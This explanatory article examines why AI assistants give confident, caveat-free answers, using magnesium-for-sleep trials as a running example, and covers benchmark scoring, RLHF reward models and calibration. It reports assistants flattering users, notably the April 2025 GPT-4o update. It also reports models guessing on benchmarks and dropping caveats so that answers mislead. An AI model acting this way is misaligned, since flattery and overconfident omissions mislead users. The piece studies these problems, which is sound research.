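# Simple answers and honest uncertainty in AI assistants

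## Simple answers, caveats and uncertainty

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually answer a question with a single reply in ordinary prose rather than a list of sources. Many of the questions people ask them have no single well-supported answer. The research may be thin, experts may disagree, or the answer may vary from person to person. Someone who asks "Will magnesium help me sleep?" would still like a yes or no, and an assistant can easily give one. A *clean takeaway* is a short, definite answer that a user can repeat or act on, without the qualifications that the evidence requires. Researchers want to know what leads assistants to give clean takeaways, how these answers affect people's beliefs, and how an assistant could stay useful while being open about the limits of its answer.

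The worry is older than chatbots. Web search engines at first ranked pages and left the reader the work of comparing them. Later they began to print one answer, taken from one page, above the list. Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, described search engines turning into a kind of oracle. The dilemma, they argued, is that users seem to like direct answers, but these have greater drawbacks than one would expect, both for users and for the people who build the engines. A reader who scrolls past "magnesium cured my insomnia" and then "no good evidence for magnesium" at least learns that there is a dispute. A direct answer taken from one of those pages hides the other, and an assistant can hide both because it composes the answer itself and need not show any page.

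### What the trials found about magnesium

Magnesium is a mineral found in food and sold cheaply as a supplement. It is popular as a sleep aid. TikTok videos about it commonly draw hundreds of thousands to millions of views, according to *Examining the Effects of Supplemental Magnesium on Self-Reported Anxiety and Sleep Quality* (Rawji, Peltier and colleagues, 2024).

There is little evidence for magnesium as a sleep aid, given how popular it is. Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, searched for every randomized trial that compared magnesium with a placebo or no treatment in older people with insomnia. They found three, with 151 participants in total. Pooling the two trials that measured how long people took to fall asleep, they calculated that the magnesium groups fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner than the placebo groups, with a 95% confidence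 interval from 7 to 27 minutes. The magnesium groups also slept 16 minutes longer, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In the largest of the three trials, the placebo group improved as much as the magnesium group on a sleep questionnaire. Mah and Pitre rated all the evidence as low or very low quality, which in the grading system they used means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.

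In a later and better trial, *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) gave 155 German adults aged 18 to 65 either 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for four weeks. On a 28-point insomnia scale, the magnesium group improved by 3.9 points and the placebo group by 2.3. The effect was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the groups did not differ clearly on any secondary measure, including fatigue and daytime sleepiness. People who ate little magnesium seemed to gain more, but the team treated that finding as exploratory because it had measured diet with a short, unvalidated questionnaire.

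Adrian Lopresti, a co-author of that trial, then led a systematic review of 12 placebo-controlled trials. *Magnesium and sleep* (Nicolle, 2026) reports that the review found inconsistent, low-certainty evidence. It found that magnesium might modestly benefit some groups, but found no case for using it as a routine treatment for insomnia. So magnesium may improve sleep a little, perhaps mainly in people who get too little of it, but nobody has yet shown this well.

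### Three replies to one question

An assistant could turn this evidence into a clean takeaway:

> Yes. Magnesium helps you fall asleep about 17 minutes faster. Take it before bed.

It could also retreat from the question altogether:

> Magnesium may help some people sleep, but it might not help others. Results can vary, and many factors could play a role. You may wish to speak to a professional.

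Or it could commit itself as far as the trials allow:

> Magnesium might help you sleep, but probably not much. In trials so far, it improved sleep slightly or not at all, and most of the trials were small or poorly reported. The benefit may be larger if your diet is low in magnesium. If your kidneys are healthy and you take no medicines that interact with it, 250 mg before bed for four weeks is cheap to try. Specialists disagree about whether to recommend it.

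The evasive reply contains nothing false, but it would apply equally well to lavender oil or warm milk, and an assistant could have written it before anyone had run a trial. The committed reply is useful because it rules things out. The reader learns that a large effect is unlikely and that a month is long enough for a try. But it is several times as long as the clean takeaway, and a tired person at midnight may not read to the end.

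The clean takeaway leaves out four things that were in the committed reply. One is how certain the answer is. The 17 minutes come from two trials with 55 people in total, but "helps you fall asleep about 17 minutes faster" sounds like a well-established fact about magnesium.

Another caveat is whom the answer applies to. Participants in those two trials were on average 65 and 69 years old, and 43 of the 55 came from a trial in Iran that excluded anyone whose diet already supplied more than three quarters of the recommended magnesium. A well-fed thirty-year-old who reads "helps you" is very different from the people in whom the trials found the effect.

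The clean takeaway also drops the conditions. The two trials behind the 17 minutes gave 500 mg or more a day, spread over two or three doses, so "take it before bed" does not even describe what the participants did. Safety has conditions too. The US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, NCCIH (2024), in *In the News*, warned that high intakes from supplements can cause diarrhoea, nausea and cramps, and that extremely high intakes can stop the heart. *The Circadian Diet in Age-Related Neurodegeneration* (2026) adds kidney function and other medicines to the list of things to consider, and cautions against turning the dose from one small insomnia trial into routine advice for all older patients. (Kidney disease could as well go under "for whom". The line between the two is not sharp, and not much hangs on it.)

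Last, a simple takeaway leaves out the disagreement among researchers. Rawji and colleagues counted five positive results among eight sleep studies and judged magnesium "likely useful" for mild insomnia, particularly in people who are short of it. NCCIH found too little rigorous evidence to decide either way. Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal found no link between taking magnesium and sleep in a Swiss population study (*Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, 2026) and would not recommend it for sleep disorders. Their study could have missed a benefit, since people who sleep badly are presumably the most likely to buy magnesium. Mah and Pitre called the literature too poor for doctors to make well-informed recommendations, but allowed that the trials may support magnesium anyway because it is so cheap and easy to get.

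### True sentences that mislead

An assistant can omit any of the four without stating a falsehood. "In clinical trials, older adults who took magnesium fell asleep 17 minutes sooner than those who took a placebo" is an accurate report of the pooled result. It includes the population and the comparison and omits only how weak the trials were. A reader will still come away believing that researchers have settled the matter, which the evidence does not support. People generally assume that a speaker who knew of a serious weakness would have mentioned it, so they take silence as a sign that there is none.

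The same thing happens with "Five out of eight studies found that magnesium improved sleep." Rawji and colleagues report that count themselves, but two of the five were open pilot studies, with ten and eleven patients who all knew what they were taking.

Sceptical answers can also mislead, because a simple "no" can overstate the evidence as much as a simple "yes". "There is no good evidence that magnesium treats insomnia" is a defensible sentence, but many readers will take it to mean that magnesium does not work. To prevent that reading, Lopresti told Nicolle, "Our review doesn't establish that magnesium is ineffective."

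Checking an assistant's sentences one by one for truth will therefore not catch this kind of error. The checker also has to ask what a reasonable reader would conclude, and whether a fact the assistant left out would have changed that conclusion.

### Hedges, caveats and a model's own uncertainty

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the confidence a sentence expresses, such as "probably", "may" or "I am not sure". A *caveat*, though people often use the two words interchangeably, states a limit on the answer, such as weak evidence, a condition, an exception or a dispute among experts. "Magnesium probably helps" has only a hedge. "Two trials with 55 older adults found a benefit" has no hedge but includes caveats about the amount of evidence and the people studied, which readers can check against their own case. The evasive reply above is nearly all hedges, so it feels cautious but gives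 the reader almost no information.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes a model's *intrinsic uncertainty*, how unsure it is internally, from its *linguistic uncertainty*, the doubt its words express. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic uncertainty by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers conflict. One of the paper's sample questions is which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. If a model names one station in 12 of 20 attempts and others in the remaining eight, its intrinsic confidence in that station is roughly 60%. Stating the station's name without a hedge would express far more confidence than the model has, while "I think it was this one, but I could be wrong" would come close to matching it. A match between a model's words and its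 internal state is called *faithful uncertainty*.

Faithful uncertainty does not require the model to be right. A model that gives the same wrong station 20 times out of 20, and states it firmly, is faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes. They see the goal's modesty as an advantage, because a model may be unable to determine whether its answer is true but could in principle detect and report its own tendency to give varying answers.

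Faithfully expressing a model's intrinsic uncertainty is not enough, though, for a question like the one about magnesium. Suppose a model was trained on many favorable articles about supplements and answers "yes" every time. Its intrinsic uncertainty is low, so a confident "yes" is faithful, even though the trials are weak and the reviewers disagree. To convey the uncertainty in the evidence, the model needs information about the state of the research, not just about its own confidence, and has to include it in the answer. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers and exclude contested claims. They observe that a single confidence score is not enough even within that scope, because a model can be uncertain for different reasons, and "it depends on what you meant" calls for a different response from the user than "I do not recall".

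### Why "60% sure" can be accurate and useless

There are two ways to grade the confidence numbers a model attaches to its answers. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have good calibration without good discrimination. Yona and colleagues give a simple example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% to every answer.

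Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Assistant A marks every answer "60% sure". Assistant B marks 50 answers "90% sure", of which 45 are right, and the other 50 "30% sure", of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, since every label matches its success rate. A user who has time to check half the answers can check B's 50 doubtful ones, which leaves only five errors in the unchecked half. The same user would have to choose blindly among A's answers and should expect about 20 errors to remain. A's "60%" accurately describes its average performance but doesn't help the user judge any particular answer.

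The usual score for discrimination is called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Assistant A scores 0.5 and assistant B about 0.81. (The two properties can also come apart the other way. A model that marks all its right answers 99% and all its wrong ones 95% discriminates perfectly and is badly overconfident.)

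Real models are closer to B than to A, but still worryingly close to A. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC scores on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with good calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and wrong answers on a quarter of its questions. To cut its errors to 5% by declining whenever its confidence was low, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. This is their main reason for wanting models to answer with an honest hedge instead of refusing. It doesn't justify hedging every answer, because an assistant that ends every reply with "I may be wrong" is like A in that readers can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

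### Learning from people's choices

Companies first train a model to predict text from a large body of writing, and then tune it on human judgments. Raters see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would like a given answer. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Truthful answers and honest doubt earn higher scores only as far as raters noticed and valued them. If raters tend to pick "Yes, take magnesium" over "Possibly, but expect little", the reward model will score answers like the first one higher, and the assistant will learn to leave the caveats out.

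This pressure is different from *sycophancy*, the researchers' term for flattery in which an assistant bends its answer toward what the user already believes. A person who asks "Will magnesium help me sleep?" has expressed no opinion to agree with. A blunt "No, that's a myth" would disappoint a hopeful user but would still be a simple answer. Sycophantic answers can also contain many caveats. If a user credits magnesium with curing their insomnia, the assistant might reply that individual responses vary, that trials may miss such cases, and that the user could well be right.

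One way to distinguish flattery from oversimplification is to ask an assistant the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses. A flattering assistant will change its answer to match that opinion. An assistant that only oversimplifies will answer "yes" without caveats whether the user believes the claim, doubts it or is undecided, so eliminating flattery would not restore the missing caveats.

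## Why training and testing reward confident answers

Apart from flattery, researchers trace the pressure to drop caveats to two practices. Companies compare their models on tests, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance, and they tune their models on human choices, which may favor the answer that sounds more certain. Simple arithmetic shows how either practice could make a cautious model confident. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested, and the evidence on reward models is much better than the evidence on people.

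### Exams with no marks for "I don't know"

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions on which developers score and compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that under this scoring, declining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the question. There are finitely many plausible answers and one of them is right, so at least one has some chance above zero. Giving that answer earns more than zero on average, while declining earns zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A model that guesses "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores higher on average than a model that admits it doesn't know.

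Over thousands of questions, this policy raises a model's score by a few points but adds many errors. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, ran two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly. When the team told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%.

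Nearly all prominent benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses an AI grader to score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same pattern in four dominant benchmarks. It also finds that even a blind guess beats declining on a multiple-choice test, while a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

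Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have a similar flaw. One such test, AgentBench, scores its database tasks by comparing the final state of a table with the correct one. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number therefore scores as high as one that looked it up. In another test, WebArena, an agent that takes extra steps to check may reach the step limit and score zero.

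Benchmark scores affect how models behave because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version they release. The effect is direct if a company also uses right-or-wrong marks as the reward during training. Kalai and colleagues showed how relying on accuracy scores can lead developers to reject a simple, useful remedy for false answers. They asked four leading models of early 2026 each question twice and had them decline to answer if the two answers didn't match. Errors fell for all four models, but accuracy fell too, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, so a team judged on accuracy alone would have rejected the remedy.

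Marking explains why false answers persist, and the same paper also explains where they start. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out the way it can work out the spelling of a rare word. In an idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent an answer for at least about a fifth of them, even if every sentence it read was true. Later training then has to teach the model to decline, even though the exams penalise it for declining.

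### Charging for errors

The obvious repair is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Say a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

> p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than, say, 75% likely to be right can work backwards from that threshold, t, by setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and it does better to decline. With a penalty of 1 point the threshold drops to 50%. The same model should expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

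Whether a model that is 60% sure should answer depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong guess about an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Wrongly telling someone that magnesium helps with sleep would do most people little harm, but stating the wrong dose for someone with kidney disease could do much more.

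Penalties for errors are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim it as theirs. Their proposal is to print the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A model that cannot see the marking scheme has to pick one level of caution for every occasion. A model that can see it could guess freely on one exam and hold back on another, as students do, and its caution would no longer cost it a place on the leaderboard. In the version they tested, declining earned t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, which creates the same incentive on a different scale. With the rubric in view, the ask-twice remedy raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including no penalty at all. (With no penalty the model used its second attempt to pick the better of two answers and never declined.)

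The rubric did not make the models good at judging how likely they were to be right. Without the remedy, they generally declined more often as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by declining every question.

Smaller models did even worse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used open rubrics to test 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, Moon raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The models should have declined more often, but the average rate fell by less than one percentage point.

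One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this with a prompt that gave a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked only whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Their responses depended on whether the prompt offered the words "I abstain" and hardly at all on the stakes. A high rate of "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking its chance of being right into account, at least for models of this size.

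The exam theory also covers only some of what a clean takeaway leaves out, because it is about the choice between answering and declining. A grader looking for "1847" will usually give "probably 1847" the same point, so the hedge usually doesn't affect the score, and a developer who watches the score has no reason to keep it. These exams hardly test whether an answer says whom it applies to, under what conditions, or who disputes it, because most of their questions have a single agreed answer. Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into right, wrong and declined deliberately simple, and they would like exams that can handle phrases such as "I would guess". "Will magnesium help me sleep?" would make a poor question on any of these benchmarks, but people ask assistants questions like it, and raters compare the replies.

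### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Developers usually fit the scores to raters' choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It says that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be chosen. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring option is chosen.

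Suppose two answers about magnesium are identical except that one opens with "I'm not certain, but", and raters pick the unhedged answer 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward model will learn to score the unhedged answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. They also penalize it for drifting away from the original model, because an assistant trained only to raise its score tends to find odd ways of doing so. The usual penalty is a coefficient β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the original ones. The best possible balance between score and drift comes from multiplying the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds between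 any two answers therefore change by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. An assistant that used to hedge half the time would now leave the hedge out 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the hedged answer. Even an assistant that began by hedging nine times in ten would leave the hedge out more than six times as often as it included it. With β = 1, the factor would be only 1.5, and an assistant that started by hedging half the time would hedge 40% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred the hedged answer.

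This calculation assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward model has learned the 60% exactly, and that the two answers don't differ in any other way. It also assumes that the reward model is the only source of reward and that training reaches the best possible trade-off, though real training often stops well short. The 0.1 is illustrative, since the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. The gap may also vary between questions. A reward model scores each answer in light of the question, so if raters rewarded hedges on doubtful questions and punished them on easy ones, the assistant could learn to hedge in the right places. Still, the calculation shows that training can remove hedges even if raters only modestly prefer answers without them.

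### What raters actually chose

The lean does exist in the data, though it is smaller than 60 to 40. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets of paired answers for hedges and for the opposite, phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When a hedged text met a plain one, raters preferred the hedged text 9% less often. If that means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the calculation above would multiply the odds against hedging by 6 instead of 58. (If it means that hedged texts won 91 times for every 100 wins by plain ones, the factor is only about 2.6.)

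Raters also preferred plain statements to ones with phrases like "I'm certain", again by 9%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people dislike expressions of doubt but have no preference for expressions of certainty. The plain statements that raters preferred are also the usual form of a clean takeaway. Readers don't treat such statements as neutral. In a small experiment in the same paper, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain.

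The study also compared models from before and after the preference stage of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version tuned on example answers used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. That fits the theory, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the versions may differ in ways other than the raters' influence.

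In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. An AI annotator judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the team scored how well those judgments matched the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores related to confidence were small: 0.10 for making more confident statements and −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. A score of 0.10 would result if the more confident reply won 55% of all pairs, or if the replies differed in confidence in only half the pairs and the more confident one won 60% of those. Findeis and colleagues warn that the scores are correlations, so voters may have been responding to something that tends to come with confidence. That could be accuracy, since factual correctness scored 0.11 and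 replies need less hedging when the model has the right answer.

The same votes are evidence against one part of the clean-takeaway explanation, because visitors favoured longer replies (0.16) and marked down concise ones (−0.09). If the voting influences assistants, it pushes them toward long, well-formatted and confident answers, which at least have room for caveats.

Raters are not very good at penalising errors, which matters because an unhedged answer is only a problem when it may be wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had annotators score answers overall and mark specific faults, then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. It found that factual errors and inconsistencies counted, but much less than other faults. The researchers suspected that annotators' first impressions of an answer influenced the rest of their judgements.

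### What reward models make of a hedge

A reward model can turn raters' slight preference into a strong one before the assistant is trained. Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model trained on the datasets they had searched. They gave it replies with different openings to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies marked as certain 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. Capital-city snippets may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but it suggests that the reward model had turned a mild preference into a nearly absolute one.

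Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top scorer on a leading reward-model benchmark, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, then measured again with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the right answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

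| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | Drop after the correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, has the smallest drop, but it had less room to drop because it picked the right answer to maths problems only about half the time to begin with. The results for the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, are more worrying. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it preferred a hedged right answer to a blunt wrong one only 46% of the time. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, it chose the hedged version in only 2.4% of cases, so an assistant trained on such scores would be rewarded more for leaving the hedge off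 a wrong answer.

The preference for direct answers barely weakened on questions the reward model itself got wrong, which is where it can do harm. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form of a right answer 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong.

Fein and colleagues found a correction that needs no retraining. Just before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. The team recorded these lists for many answers, each with and without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents hedging. At scoring time, they removed the part of each answer's list that lay along this direction and let the model compute its score from the rest. This brought the drop in accuracy close to zero for most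 of the models and left their average result on a general test of reward models unchanged, at 70.1%.

After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form on 65% of the MMLU questions it could answer and only 34% of those it couldn't. So the model had some usable information about its own reliability, which its bias against hedges had been masking.

A related experiment had mixed results. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models gave higher scores to high confidence on right answers and to low confidence on wrong ones. Removing the matching directions raised the correlation for one model from 0.18 to 0.39. At the same strength, it lowered the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the directions in that model carried information about which answers were right. Developers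 would therefore have to tune the correction for each model. The team did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much hedging would come back in practice.

The same method did not work for flattery. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreeing with the user, the reward models favored agreement less, whether the user was right or wrong. This is some evidence that flattery and the penalty on hedges are separate faults that need different fixes.

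Answers with caveats may also score lower because they are longer. Older reward models gave longer answers higher scores almost regardless of content, and developers have since trained that out. Fein and colleagues found that some newer models instead penalise length. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked correct solutions to maths problems above wrong ones 81% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. The added words in that test were padding, and a good caveat adds information, but a model that penalises length itself will mark down both.

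### Vague answers score well too

Reward models sometimes score vague answers above detailed ones, so they don't simply reward definite answers. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. One answer in each pair went into detail on a few points, and the other touched on many aspects without saying much about any of them. Four reward models preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time. Three of the researchers judged the same pairs, and the reward models' preferences differed from their majority verdict on more than half of them.

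An answer can be vague without being hedged. The paper's short example of a vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." It has no "may" or "perhaps", but each claim is too loose to be clearly wrong. Together with the penalty on hedges, this suggests that an assistant might learn to say "Magnesium supports relaxation, healthy sleep patterns and overall wellbeing." That sentence sounds confident and contains no caveat, but it gives no clear takeaway and no trial could refute it.

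There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, knowing what the study was about. The instructions for writing the vague versions asked for an overview that sounded comprehensive, so the reward models may have been rewarding apparent coverage rather than vagueness. The vague answer in the paper's longer example is also laid out as a series of labelled points, and the paper's tests found that reward models very strongly favour list-like structure.

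Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference for vague answers by changing the training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague, and retrained the reward models on the new pairs, with the originally preferred answer still marked as better. The preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points and disagreement with the human judges by about 23, while scores on a general test barely changed. Developers could build similar pairs for missing caveats, in which the rejected answer states the same conclusion but leaves out the condition that matters. To do so, they would first need raters who could identify that condition.

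### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, user feedback changed ChatGPT, a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them to a degree that many found absurd. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began returning users to the previous version the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

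One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

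This is direct evidence about flattery but only indirect evidence about caveats. OpenAI doesn't say whether the updated model hedged less or left out more conditions, and a model that validates a user's doubts may even have hedged more. People outside the company also can't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

Users who rate a reply with a thumbs up or down do so shortly after reading it, when an evasive answer about magnesium is annoying and a clear takeaway is satisfying. A user who needed the warning about kidney function finds out weeks later, if ever, and the rating does not reflect that. Ratings given this early cannot easily reward a caveat that proves useful only later. This argument is based on how the button works, and nobody has yet published a measurement of the effect from a deployed assistant's feedback data.

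### From reward scores to real users

The proofs and the tests of reward models provide a good deal of evidence about incentives but much less about what people want from an answer.

Kalai and colleagues proved what a model should do to maximise its marks. The models in Moon's study did not do this when shown the scoring rules, so the proof is a better guide to the choices of developers, who do try to maximise marks, than to the reasoning of any particular model. Preference training has a similar gap between its formula and people's actual preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula treats a 60 to 40 split as a fact about the two answers. But the split could come from a population in which six in ten people firmly want the unhedged answer, or equally from people who hardly care and lean slightly toward whichever answer sounds smoother. The formula gives both cases the same reward gap, and training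 amplifies both in the same way.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives reason to think that many choices are of the second kind. It lists several ways ratings go wrong. Hurried raters rely on surface features, and raters who must choose will do so even when they have no view. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever stands out. In an answer that gives a clear verdict but omits a condition, the verdict stands out more than the omission.

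The hedges in these studies also gave no reason for the doubt, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When a question has one right answer, it is fair to prefer that answer without the hedge, and Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking also places a direct right answer at least level with a hedged one. A rater who marks down that phrase might still be glad to read that the magnesium trials were in people in their sixties, most of whom ate too little magnesium. None of the reward-model tests included a caveat like this. Zhou and colleagues searched their datasets for hedging phrases, so they would have counted a caveat stated as a fact as plain text.

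The researchers could test only public reward models, all fairly small, because companies keep their own private. OpenAI says it combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules with signals for what users like. Some of those signals could keep training from removing caveats.

Finally, a rater compares two answers, often to somebody else's question, whereas a user sees one answer to a question that matters to them and may act on it. Finding out whether users would prefer an answer without caveats requires experiments with users themselves.

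## Measurements of what AI assistants leave out

Incentives make it likely that assistants drop caveats, but researchers have to check actual answers to find out. Omissions are harder to check for than errors because they can't be seen in the answer alone, so researchers need something to compare it with. If a model summarises a paper, they can look up the limitations in the paper. If it answers factual questions, they can grade the answers and see whether the wrong ones were hedged. When nobody knows the right answer, as with the meaning of a friend's silence, they have to decide beforehand what counts as a suitably open reply, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

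All of these studies grade outputs, so they don't show why a caveat is missing. Training may have discouraged it, the prompt may have left no room for it, or the model may have lacked the information, and the answer would look the same in each case. The grades also don't show whether the answer misled anyone.

### From one trial to everyone

The most detailed evidence is about scope, meaning the people, doses and circumstances to which a finding applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research papers. Most of the summaries covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from broader journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length medical articles. The project began in January 2024 with four models and added six newer ones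 in March 2025.

Two coders checked every text for three marks of a broad conclusion. One is the *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "children like sweets". In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but neither affected body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

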